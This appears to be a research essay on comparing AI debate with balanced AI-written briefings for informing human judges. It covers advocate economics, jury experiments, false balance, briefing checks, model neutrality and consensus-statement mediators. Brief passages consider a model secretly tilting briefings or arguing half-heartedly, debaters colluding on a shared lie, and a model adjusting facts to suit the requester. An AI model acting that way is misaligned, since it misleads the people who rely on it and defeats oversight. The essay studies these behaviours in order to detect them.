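Often the same model would write the briefing and play both debaters. A hidden preference could then spoil both procedures at once, since the model might tilt its briefings and also argue half-heartedly for the side it disfavours. Let *d*′ be accuracy after a debate of that kind. If *h* is greater than *d* and *d*′ is greater than *s*, the briefing is better when

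*p* < (*h* − *d*) / [(*h* − *d*) + (*d*′ − *s*)].

With *d*′ at 55%, the break-even point is 0.08/0.18, or 44%. If *d*′ is no higher than *s*, the opponent provides no protection and the briefing is better at every rate of tilt. An experiment that tilts the briefing should therefore include some debates in which researchers have secretly told both debaters to favour the same answer, so that it doesn't compare a compromised author only with uncompromised debaters.

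*p* has to come from an audit of the model's ordinary output, not from the experiment. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) is somewhat encouraging. It examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles, produced by the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser, and found them broadly accurate and less politically biased than their sources. But an average improvement doesn't show how many individual summaries were slanted. Summarising also doesn't test how a model decides which facts to look for, as a briefing's author must, because someone else has already selected the facts in the article.

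### The economics of advocates

According to *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that an unsophisticated decision maker will reach a fully informed decision if the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In that kind of model, the parties can withhold facts but cannot invent them. Any fact that matters helps one side, and that side discloses it. Someone who hears from only one interested party has to be suspicious and assume that any omitted fact would have hurt that party's case. In laboratory experiments on disclosure, people tend not to be suspicious enough.

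Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider who will look for the facts. If an investigator's reward depends on the decision, finding a strong point for the road charge moves the decision one way, and finding an equally strong point against it moves the decision back. An investigator who finds both therefore loses the benefit of finding the first. Two advocates who gain from opposite outcomes each have a reason to keep looking. The argument is weaker if someone can reward the briefing's author for each relevant fact it finds. AI developers may be able to do this when they train the author, but only if they can recognise a relevant fact.

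*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models a decision maker who picks an adviser from people with the same goals but different opinions. In the model, an adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker has a stronger incentive to gather information but also reveals less of what they find. The decision maker still benefits from some disagreement.

Together, advocates may also give a distorted picture. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that an adversarial court relies on the most favourable evidence from each side, while an idealised neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. They find that neither procedure is always better. For example, five studies of the road charge might estimate that it would save bus passengers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 minutes. If the advocates quote only 12 and 1, a judge who splits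 the difference arrives at 6.5, although the average is 4 and four of the five studies found 3 or less. A briefing that reported all five would serve the judge better, unless its author had missed a study that an advocate would have found.

It matters whether the advocates can lie. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Hyun Song Shin found that hearing two opposed parties was strictly better than an arbitrator's own investigation, even if the arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) changed the model to let the parties misrepresent their information, and found that there were always some conditions under which the arbitrator's own investigation yielded more. AI debaters can misrepresent things too. Khan and colleagues' tool for marking genuine quotations brought their debates closer to Shin's assumptions, but a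 debate about the effects of a road charge has no single text to quote from.

Another objection to using advocates in court is that their resources may be unequal. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, conclude that a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial procedure, but that neutral investigation may still be better because a litigant's wealth limits what they can spend. This is mostly not a problem when two copies of one model debate with equal computation, but the copies' interests may not be opposed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that when both parties do better by keeping the decision maker partly uninformed, they can collude to reveal little. Irving and colleagues make one side's win the other's loss for a similar reason, since debaters who could both be rewarded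 for seeming honest might agree on the same lie.

### Experiments with neutral and opposed experts

Courts have used both adversarial experts and neutral ones appointed by the court, and a few experiments compare them. Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991), in *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, showed 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. The expert testified either as an adversarial witness or as a neutral one appointed by the court, and the testimony was either one-sided or balanced. A separate group heard no expert. Of the participants, 540 deliberated as jurors and 146 were alternates, who did not deliberate.

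Jurors gave the neutral expert's testimony no more weight than the adversarial expert's. Those who deliberated responded less to the content of the neutral expert's testimony. If people read briefings the same way, a neutral label would weaken the effect of a tilted text but also make an honest one less useful, bringing *s* and *h* closer together.

In *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, Cooper and Hall (2000) found that a neutral expert had more influence. Their mock jurors considered a claim for injuries from a car accident. Each side had hired a medical expert, and in some conditions a court-appointed expert also testified, in favour of either the plaintiff or the defendant. Jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert favoured a corporate defendant.

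The difference may be that Cooper and Hall's court expert took a side, breaking a tie between two other experts, and the jurors may have used this as a shortcut. A balanced briefing takes no side, but a tilted one that followed an evenly matched debate could break the tie in the same way. Neither experiment had a known correct verdict, so they show how much influence a neutral expert has but not whether verdicts improved.

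Boudreau and McCubbins used mathematics problems, which have correct answers. For each problem they picked two of their 324 student participants to act as experts and showed them the answer. One expert earned 50 cents for each of the other participants who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other expert's payments were reversed. Everyone knew about this arrangement, but the other participants did not know which expert was which. They had 60 seconds to answer.

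| What participants received | Increase in the chance of a correct answer over working alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Each expert's stated answer | 14 points (0 to 28) |
| Stated answers with reasons, and up to three turns each to argue | 44 points (33 to 56) |
| Stated answers, after the experimenter had replaced any false ones | 54 points (47 to 62) |
| Stated answers, with a $15 fine for lying | 56 points (50 to 63) |

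No group heard from a single neutral expert, but the group whose experimenter corrected every false answer comes closest to reading an honest briefing, because its participants knew that everything they received was true. The exchange of reasons resembles a debate with assigned sides, because the helpful expert always told the truth and the other always lied. Participants who got the corrected answers gained about ten points more than those who read the exchange, although the intervals overlap.

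Exchanging reasons gained 30 points over bare answers, but a single reason from each expert might have produced most of that gain, since the comparison group saw no reasons at all. The result therefore may not conflict with the AI experiments, in which replies added almost nothing. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) report in *Competition in the Courtroom* that the exchange closed the gap between students with high and low scores on a mathematics test, but not the gap between easy and difficult problems.

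Evidence on cross-examination, the courtroom's version of rebuttal, is mixed. In *Individual versus group decision making*, questions that exposed the flaws in a weak scientific study made mock jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, partly by making their deliberation more productive. Some earlier experiments without deliberation had found no such benefit, which matters here because judges of AI debates usually decide alone. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the court that the other side has withheld something. In this theoretical model, cross-examination without suitable safeguards makes the court's decisions worse.

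### Whether readers notice a slant

A tilted briefing does damage mainly when readers don't recognise the tilt, and recent experiments suggest that many readers would not. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 participants saw mock search results on publicly debated topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing either benefits or harms, and others had none. Readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved toward the summary's position.

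*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the AI's position, and most noticed neither the bias nor its effect. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and warning them in advance made no difference. The effect was weaker when participants read similar suggestions as static text, which is closer to reading a briefing.

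Warnings worked better in Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). They had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a short notice that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced attitude change by 48%. Telling participants which way the chatbot would argue, in addition to the notice, did not significantly reduce it further.

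The two sets of results may differ because a chatbot that argues against someone's view is easy to resist once they know its purpose, while a suggested phrase becomes part of their own writing. A briefing falls between these, because readers do not have to adopt its sentences, but it does not openly argue with them either.

Debate judges know that each advocate wants to win, which serves as a warning about bias. If the briefing's readers get no such warning, a difference between the groups may come from the warning rather than from the debate itself. Researchers can test this by telling half of the briefing's readers that its author may have favoured one answer.

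That sentence could also make people distrust an honest briefing. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but every chatbot in their study was trying to persuade, so they could not measure how a warning affects people's response to honest advice. In the invented example above, if a warning raised accuracy after a tilted briefing from 45% to 60% and lowered it after an honest one from 80% to 78%, the break-even point would rise from 23% to 33%. If accuracy after the honest briefing fell to 74% instead, the break-even point would drop to 14%, and the warning would weaken the case for the briefing.

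## Writing a balanced briefing and checking that it is balanced

Organisers of deliberative polls have been writing balanced briefings for decades, and a team that wants an AI model to write one can use most of their procedure. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. Organisers have used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to *What is Deliberative Polling®?* by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

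### How deliberative polls produce their material

The lab sends participants what it calls "carefully balanced briefing materials" and publishes them, so anyone can check them for bias.

The basic unit of a briefing is a proposal, meaning one specific thing that a government or company could do, followed by arguments for and against it. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the briefing material for America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 registered voters. The material contained 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. For each one, the organisers tried to state concisely the strongest evidence-based arguments on both sides. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee vetted the text, which the organisers also condensed into short videos.

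The format also suits newer subjects. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll that Meta and Stanford held about how AI chatbots should treat their users. Its 38 proposals came with background information and with pros and cons that posed a trade-off. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another poll, which the Stanford lab held in October 2025 on Colorado's law about AI systems that make decisions about consumers. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses 65 proposals from four earlier polls to study how chatbots influence opinion. Researchers who need policy questions for a debate experiment could take them from the same polls.

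The advisory committee is mainly responsible for keeping the material fair. For a poll on housing, Siu, in *Deliberative Polling®*, would include housing experts, environmentalists, building contractors, policymakers, civil society organisations and residents of the neighbourhoods concerned. She warns that a balanced committee can be hard to assemble. *Deliberative Democracy and Resource Rents in Tanzania* (Birdsall 2015) registered in advance a trial that used a half-hour video about what to do with newly discovered natural gas. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties contributed to the script and approved it.

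*Greater Houston Deliberates* is a typical finished briefing. The University of Houston's Hobby School prepared it for a deliberative poll on immigration policy, with advisers from across the political spectrum. Each proposal has a two-column table of numbered arguments. One proposal would require all private businesses to use E-Verify, a government system for checking that someone may legally work. An argument in favour is that it "would encourage legitimately motivated undocumented workers to seek legal permits", and one against is that it "could harm Hispanic and other migrant workers who pay taxes".

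The number of arguments differs between the columns on six of the first twelve proposals. For example, referring suspected immigration violators to the federal government has three arguments for and two against, and public funding for immigrants' legal services has six for and five against. But across all twelve proposals, the more restrictive and more permissive positions have 43 arguments each.

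A briefing with equal numbers of arguments on each side can still have other problems. On E-Verify, there are four arguments on each side, but those against it total 108 words and those in favour total 79. One of the arguments against refers to "a time of record unemployment", while an argument on the next page, for expanding work visas, refers to "record low unemployment figures". At least one of these must be wrong, and readers can't tell which. On student financial aid, one column contains the claim that many undocumented immigrants pay no tax and the other that most pay some, but neither gives a figure. Advisers who each checked that their own side was represented could easily have missed these problems. An AI-written briefing therefore needs someone to check every claim against a source, as well as a review for balance.

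### Five steps for an AI-written briefing

The same procedure can be adapted for an AI author. The road charge example illustrates each step, though the proposal's details and the evidence are invented.

1. Fix the question and the options. "Should the city charge drivers?" leaves readers to imagine different charges. "Should the council adopt its draft £5 charge for driving into the centre at rush hour?" gives everyone the same proposal. The options are to adopt the draft or reject it. If the briefing also discusses a third option, such as adopting the charge with a discount, the debaters need permission to discuss it too.

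2. Fix the pool of evidence, and give the same pool to the debaters. For the road charge it might contain the council's draft, five studies of bus journey times, the bus timetable and interviews with hospital staff. People on each side should nominate documents, since a one-sided pool will tilt everything that anyone writes from it. Numbering the documents lets both the debaters and the briefing's author cite them, and lets a checker trace each claim. The pool should hold more than either text can use, so that choosing what matters remains part of the task.

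3. Draft the strongest case for each option separately, in two runs of the model with the same word limit. A model that writes both cases at once may weaken the one it finds less convincing. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, guarded against this when they needed short cases for both sides of contested questions. They had a second copy of the model act as a critic, to make sure that each case held its position and did not concede to the other side.

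4. Merge the drafts into one text with one voice. The merged version should use the same words for the same things throughout, so that the proposal is not a "charge" in one paragraph and a "tax" in the next. It should also separate what both sides accept, what they dispute as a matter of fact, and what they would still dispute if they agreed on all the facts.

5. Have people who hold each view review the result. They should be free to strengthen their own side's case, but should be able to cut the other side's only where they can show an error. Otherwise each round of review will remove the most effective arguments. The reviewers have to agree only that the briefing is fair, whereas a consensus statement, the subject of the next section, also seeks their agreement on substance.

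One argument for using advocates is that each has a reason to keep looking for facts that help its side, but a fixed pool limits that search to what the documents already contain. A team that wants to test this advantage should let both the debaters and the briefing's author search for evidence, with the same tools and budget.

For the road charge, the five steps might produce an outline like this:

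| Part of the briefing | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the council adopt its draft £5 charge for driving into the centre at rush hour? |
| What both sides accept | Fewer people would drive. Buses would run faster. The draft contains no discount for low earners. |
| Disputed facts | How much time bus passengers would save. How many low-paid workers have no alternative to driving, which nobody has counted. |
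| Case for adopting | "Every bus passenger would arrive sooner, including the many who cannot afford a car. Revenue from the charge would pay for more buses, so the benefit would grow." |
| Case against adopting | "Hospital cleaners who start before the first bus would have to pay every working day. The draft gives them no discount, and a later promise would bind nobody." |
| Weight of the evidence | Four of the five studies put the saving at three minutes or less. The fifth put it at twelve. |
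| Dispute about values | Whether quicker journeys for many people justify a burden on a few. |

Each case has two arguments and is 28 words long. The outline makes no recommendation, and it ends with the dispute about values because no document in the pool can settle that dispute.

### Writing from the evidence or from the debate

The author could also work from a finished debate instead of the evidence, rewriting every fact and argument in the transcript as a single neutral text. Comparing the debate with this briefing tests something different from comparing it with a briefing written from the evidence.

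If the briefing's author never sees the debate, the comparison covers every stage of the two procedures: noticing what matters in the documents, choosing what to include, and presenting it. If a debater notices that the council's draft contains no discount and the briefing's author misses this, debate deserves the credit for the discovery.

A briefing distilled from the transcript would contain the missing discount because the debater found it. Any remaining difference between the groups has to come from how judges respond to the form of a debate, with its two voices and visible replies. This comparison is therefore the cleaner test of whether judges benefit from watching a contest. But the briefing will also have the debate's faults, such as leaving out the bus timetable if both debaters overlooked it.

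With both kinds of briefing, researchers can split debate's advantage in two:

debate − evidence briefing = (debate − distilled briefing) + (distilled briefing − evidence briefing).

The first term on the right measures the effect of the form and the second the effect of the content. In an invented example, judges later answer ten factual questions about the proposal and get an average of 7.4 right after the debate, 7.3 after the distilled briefing and 6.5 after the briefing written from evidence. Debate leads the evidence briefing by 0.9, of which 0.8 comes from what the debaters found in the documents and 0.1 from presenting it to the judge as a debate. The best procedure would then be to run the debate without showing it to people and give them the distilled briefing.

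Debates on the same question differ, so each distilled briefing should come from a single transcript, and judges should be randomly assigned to read either the transcript or its briefing. A team that can include only one briefing should write it from the evidence, because that is the kind of briefing people would use if they had no debate.

### Equal space and the weight of the evidence

Giving each position equal space in a text suits questions of value, but on questions of fact it can create false balance: two positions get equal standing when the evidence strongly favours one.

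In three experiments reported in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2022) had participants read articles about climate change that presented contrarian views either alone or alongside the view most experts hold. Reading the contrarian views lowered participants' estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them, and whether or not the contrarian source had relevant expertise.

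The effect doesn't require strong feelings about the subject. The Narwhal's *We're Easily Confused About What Experts Really Think, New Research Shows* describes an experiment in which Derek Koehler asked people to judge how film critics had ranked various films. Hearing from critics on both sides affected how well people judged the rankings. Koehler concluded that seeing two particular experts disagree can make people overestimate how much experts in general disagree.

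Dividing the space in proportion to the evidence works badly in a briefing. If 19 of 20 studies point the same way, the minority position gets 50 words out of 1,000, which may be too few to explain it. The judge then cannot assess the argument and has to trust the author's decision to shorten it. Proportional space also makes the briefing a poor match for a debate, in which both sides normally get the same number of words. It also can't be applied to a dispute about values, because no study can show that a cleaner's £5 matters more than a passenger's three minutes.

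A briefing can instead keep the cases equal and state the weight of the evidence separately. When Imundo and Rapp's participants read such a statement after the contrarian arguments, their estimates of expert agreement did not fall, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the consensus. "If you can remind people about the consensus view, they take that up," Rapp told Northwestern University (2022).

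In other experiments, though, people who read quotations from both sides thought there was a controversy even when they had been told of a consensus, as Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports. The position of the consensus statement may explain some of the difference, because Imundo and Rapp's participants read it last, when the opposing arguments could no longer displace it. That is a guess, but putting the statement after the two cases, as the outline above does, takes no extra work. The statement should also be specific enough for readers to check, such as "Four of the five studies put the saving at three minutes or less" rather than "most experts expect a small saving".

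A single author can state the weight of the evidence, but two assigned advocates usually will not. The advocate who relies on the twelve-minute study has an incentive to leave out the other four. The opponent will probably bring them up, but the judge may discount the point because it comes from someone who wants to win. Debate also gives each answer one advocate and equal time, which resembles the presentations that misled readers in these experiments.

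This gives a briefing a real advantage on lopsided questions, but it complicates the comparison, because if judges do better with the briefing, the statement about the evidence may be the only reason. Researchers choosing between the two procedures can leave the statement in, since a briefing used in practice would include it. Those who want to isolate the effect of the contest should show the same statement to the debate judges after the last speech.

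Someone still has to judge the weight of the evidence, and a biased author could do more damage in the sentence that summarizes it than anywhere else in the briefing. If the reviewers from both sides cannot agree on that summary, the briefing can leave it out and list only the studies and their results.

### Checks and signs of failure

Four checks can show whether a finished briefing favours one side. The research team can do the first check alone, but the other three need readers who will not be judges in the main experiment.

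| Check | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and words | Count the distinct arguments and the words for each answer | One answer has more of either, across many questions |
| Swapped order | Give half the readers the case for the proposal first and the other half the case against first | Verdicts depend on which case came first |
| Partisan ratings | Ask supporters and opponents how fully and fairly the text presents their own side's case | One camp gives its own case clearly lower ratings than the other camp does |
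| Guessing the author's side | Ask readers which answer they think the author favours | One answer gets clearly more than half the guesses |

Counting the arguments on each side is quick, but equal counts don't guarantee balance. An author can split one argument into two, or match a strong argument with a trivial one. Small differences on a single question matter less than a pattern across questions, so the Houston document looks more balanced over twelve proposals than on some individual ones.

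Order matters because a briefing has to present one side first. The Houston tables, for example, always put the arguments in favour on the left. Suppose 55% of readers support the road charge after reading the case for it first, and 47% after reading the case against it first. The order alone then shifts support by eight percentage points, perhaps as much as the effect of debate that the researchers hope to measure. If each version goes to half the judges, the order favours neither answer on average, though each judge still reads a slightly slanted text.

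Partisan ratings are probably the most informative check, because people who hold a view know which arguments a good defence of it would include. The wording of the question matters. The Program for Public Consultation (2024), which runs surveys designed to put people in the position of a policymaker, briefs respondents and then asks them to evaluate arguments for and against a proposal. These ratings can show whether the arguments on each side are about equally convincing. But if everyone finds one side less convincing, the briefing may have presented that side badly, or that side may have the weaker case. Asking both supporters and opponents whether the text leaves out or weakens any of their arguments comes closer to testing how fairly the briefing was written.

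The guessing test needs some arithmetic. If readers cannot tell which side the author favours, and must choose one, about half should choose each. With *n* readers, the 95% margin of error around a rate near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

With 200 readers, the margin of error is 6.9 percentage points, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 57%. If the true rate were 60%, a test with 200 readers would detect the difference from 50% about four times in five. Narrowing the margin to three points would take nearly 1,100 readers.

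An overall rate of 50% can also hide disagreement. Suppose 70 of 100 supporters of the charge think the author opposes it, and 70 of 100 opponents think the author supports it. The guesses split evenly, but most readers in both groups think the author is against them and may distrust what they read. Researchers should report the guesses separately for supporters and opponents. With 100 readers in each group, the margin of error grows to almost ten points.

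Passing the guessing test is weaker evidence than failing it. Most people who used the biased writing assistants described earlier did not notice the bias, and readers cannot notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. Including a deliberately slanted briefing in the test shows whether these readers can detect a slant at all. If they guess no better with the slanted briefing than with the balanced one, their result on the balanced one is little evidence that it is balanced.

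### Whether a language model will stay neutral

All of this assumes that a model can keep its own preferences out of the text. Radharapu and colleagues found that models do this better on some tasks than on others. Their No-Consensus Benchmark has about 900 questions on which people disagree, each with two possible answers. The questions range from moral dilemmas and politics to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music.

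The researchers tested five models in different roles. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it read a short case for each answer, written by another copy of itself, and chose the better one or declared a tie. In the debate role, two copies argued for three rounds and a third chose a winner or declared a tie. They measured neutrality as the share of "debatable" verdicts or ties.

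The models were fairly neutral when answering questions, especially controversial ones. On the controversial questions, neutrality fell by 79 to 96 percentage points when they judged between two cases, and by 35 to 75 points after a debate. The debaters had assigned sides, so the debate result measures the neutrality of the third copy of the model, which gave the verdict.

A judge that picks a winner is not always taking a side, since one case may have been better written. But the share of ties depended heavily on which model judged and hardly at all on which models debated. Averaged over all the questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, depending on which model supplied the debaters, and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%. The verdicts also showed some preferences, as the judges often favoured saving the most lives in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" when scientific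 results were mixed.

Writing a briefing involves some of both tasks. Describing a disagreement resembles answering a question, but deciding which arguments to keep when merging two drafts resembles judging between them, and a model's choices there may reflect a preference it would not reveal if asked for its view. Radharapu and colleagues did not test briefings, so this is only a reason to be careful. It supports having people review the merge and keeping both original drafts so that reviewers can see what the model dropped.

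In their experiments, GPT-4o usually picked a side unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral option, which suggests that the instructions for a briefing should tell the author not to recommend an answer. The experiments also suggest that an AI model helping to check the balance should score each case separately instead of comparing the cases directly. On controversial questions, neutrality fell by 46 to 68 points with separate scoring and by more with direct comparison.

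The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may behave differently. Neutrality also may not always be the right goal. The controversial questions include whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and a model that calls this debatable could create false balance. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about which questions belong in such a set.

AI developers have published their own tests for political bias. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic gave models pairs of requests on the same political topic from opposing points of view. An AI grader checked whether the model helped equally well with both, whether it acknowledged opposing arguments and whether it refused. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used questions with neutral and politically slanted wording. Its grader looked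 for several kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and covering one side more fully than the other.

If a team has a model draft the two cases separately, it needs one that helps equally with opposing requests. For the merged text, it matters more that the model covers both sides evenly within one answer. A good score on either test is a reason to consider a model, but the tests concern national political topics, so a model could pass them and still mishandle a local dispute about buses and hospital cleaners.

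The team can easily apply the paired method to the briefing itself by requesting it twice from the same evidence, once as a supporter of the road charge and once as an opponent, and comparing the results. If the missing discount appears only in the opponent's version, the model is adjusting the facts to suit whoever asks.

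## Using an AI mediator's consensus statement as the briefing

A team that doesn't want to write its own briefings might look for an AI system that already combines several points of view in one text. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. It writes consensus statements, which are meant to win the agreement of people who hold different views. These statements look like short briefings, but the system selects them for how acceptable they are to the group, which affects what they contain.

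### How the system writes a statement

The method began with *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, in which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on British policy questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. Groups of four or five people wrote down their opinions, and the model drafted 16 statements from them. A second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, and the system picked the draft with the highest average. More than 70% of the time, people preferred the results to statements from models working from a prompt alone.

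The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, adds voting and criticism. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion and usually gives reasons for it. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements.
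3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates. The researchers trained it on rankings by earlier participants.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The rule prevents several near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. Participants read a set of statements produced in this way and rank them, and the same rule picks the group's choice.
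6. Each participant privately criticises that statement. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again.

The researchers stopped after one round of criticism, but the cycle could continue. Participants never talk to each other, so the system works like a mediator who meets each party separately.

The voting rule replaced the averaging used in the 2022 system. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that averaging treats strength of feeling as comparable between people and may reward those who exaggerate. The voting rule instead uses rankings, which record only which statements each person prefers.

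### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, and their statements did not go through a round of criticism.

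The researchers also measured how united each group was by taking the difference between the shares of members who agreed and disagreed with a position. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. After using the system, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

People in another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions, with no mediator and no group statement, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that the other members' opinions alone did not cause the convergence. But these people read only a handful of short opinions, and no group in the experiment read an organised account of both sides, as a briefing would provide.

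Another problem, raised in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), is that participants' rankings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found wording that everyone could accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports a critic's philosophical objection to aiming at consensus. The critic, Volpe, points out that Habermas himself did not argue that deliberation should be structured to produce it.

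Even real agreement does not show that a group judged well. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The assembly omitted the usual fact-finding and expert testimony, so participants had little new evidence beyond what other members mentioned. We can't tell from the experiment whether the shift was wise.

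### How a consensus statement differs from a briefing

| | Consensus statement | Balanced briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | The participants' opinions | Evidence and arguments from a wider pool |
| Test for choosing the text | Whether the group will accept it | Whether it covers each side fully and fairly |
| Treatment of disagreement | Looks for wording that people on both sides can accept | Sets out the strongest case for each answer |
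| Recommendation | Often takes a position | Takes none |

A consensus statement can omit participants' arguments, as in an example that Bakker and colleagues chose at random from their divisive questions. Three people wrote about whether to lower speed limits. Two were largely content with the current limits, and the third wanted lower ones because fast driving causes pollution, wastes fuel, barely shortens journeys and kills people. According to the resulting statement, the current limits are appropriate and enforcement near schools should be stricter. It includes the points about fuel and pollution but leaves out those about deaths and journey times. A briefing on speed limits would need to cover road deaths, and it would not conclude that the current limits were right.

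Readers' quality ratings may not reveal this kind of omission. Bakker and colleagues sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling anyone. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but they did not rate the statements' quality significantly lower.

The Habermas Machine gives minority views some weight. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and each statement on a line running from agreement to disagreement. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and the first statement lay 29% of the way from the majority's position to the minority's. The statement revised after the criticisms lay 36% of the way. But the measure captures only which way a statement leans, not which arguments it contains, so a statement could move toward the opponents of a road charge by sounding more doubtful,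 without mentioning the hospital cleaners.

A related study suggests that AI summaries tend to lose unusual reasons as well as unpopular conclusions. This matters for a briefing, which needs to keep good reasons even when they are uncommon. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised public opinions on subjects such as tariffs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented people who thought they were in the minority up to 0.08 less well than everyone else. Opinions that software identified as having uncommon reasoning, including some that reached a popular conclusion, were represented 0.03 to 0.04 less well. The gaps are small and the scores come from an automated judge, but randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap.

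### When the most acceptable statement omits the deciding fact

Suppose five residents use an AI mediator to discuss the council's proposed road charge. Four like the idea. The fifth is a hospital cleaner who starts work before the first bus. The system compares two draft consensus statements, and its second model predicts how much each person would agree with each one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Draft statement | Each of the four supporters | The cleaner | Average |
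|---|---|---|---|
| A. "We want faster buses, and any charge must be fair to people on low incomes." | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| B. "The draft would speed up the buses, but it has no discount, so cleaners who start before the first bus would pay £5 a day." | 4 | 7 | 4.6 |

Statement A has the higher average and would also win a vote, since four of the five people prefer it. It would even win under a rule that considers only the least satisfied person, who gives A a 5 and B a 4. Changing the rule does not help here because everybody can accept A, including the cleaner. (In their own tests, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in agreement between rules that favour the average member and rules that favour the least satisfied one.)

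Yet only B includes the fact that should decide the question, which is that the draft has no discount. If residents mean what they say in A, they should oppose the draft until the council adds one, but nobody could learn from A that it is missing. *Agora* (2026) presents a tool for teaching people to find consensus. Its scoring guide covers the same problem, noting that an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality.

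The round of criticism might save the missing fact, since the cleaner could object to A. But this works only if somebody in the group knows what the draft contains. If one resident in 20 knows, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

With 50 people the chance rises to about 92%, but the statement then has to cover many more opinions, which leaves less room for the fact. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking endorsement from large groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance.

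The system also cannot check what participants tell it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. If all five residents wrongly believed that the draft included a discount, a statement praising the discount might win unanimous support.

### Adding information to the process

The 2026 paper says that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of information and concentrated on combining opinions fairly. Tessler and colleagues propose several ways to add it:

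- An AI "expert on tap" could answer questions, using either a vetted set of balanced material or web searches.
- Before the group meets, an AI assistant could help each person learn about the topic, test their assumptions and correct false beliefs.
- An AI coach could ask questions that help people explain their views, so that articulate participants have less of an advantage.
- Participants could add context to each other's factual claims or challenge them, as users do in Community Notes on the social network X. The mediator's method of combining preferences would then identify the notes with broad support.

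The coaching idea has some experimental support. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 people in 391 small groups. Some of them first talked to a chatbot that helped them reflect without steering them toward a view. The quality of their later discussion was 0.31 standard deviations higher than in groups that had not reflected, and 0.27 higher than in groups that had reflected without help. The second comparison suggests that the chatbot contributed something beyond extra time to think. The study measured the quality of the discussion, including how well people justified their arguments, but not whether they reached better conclusions.

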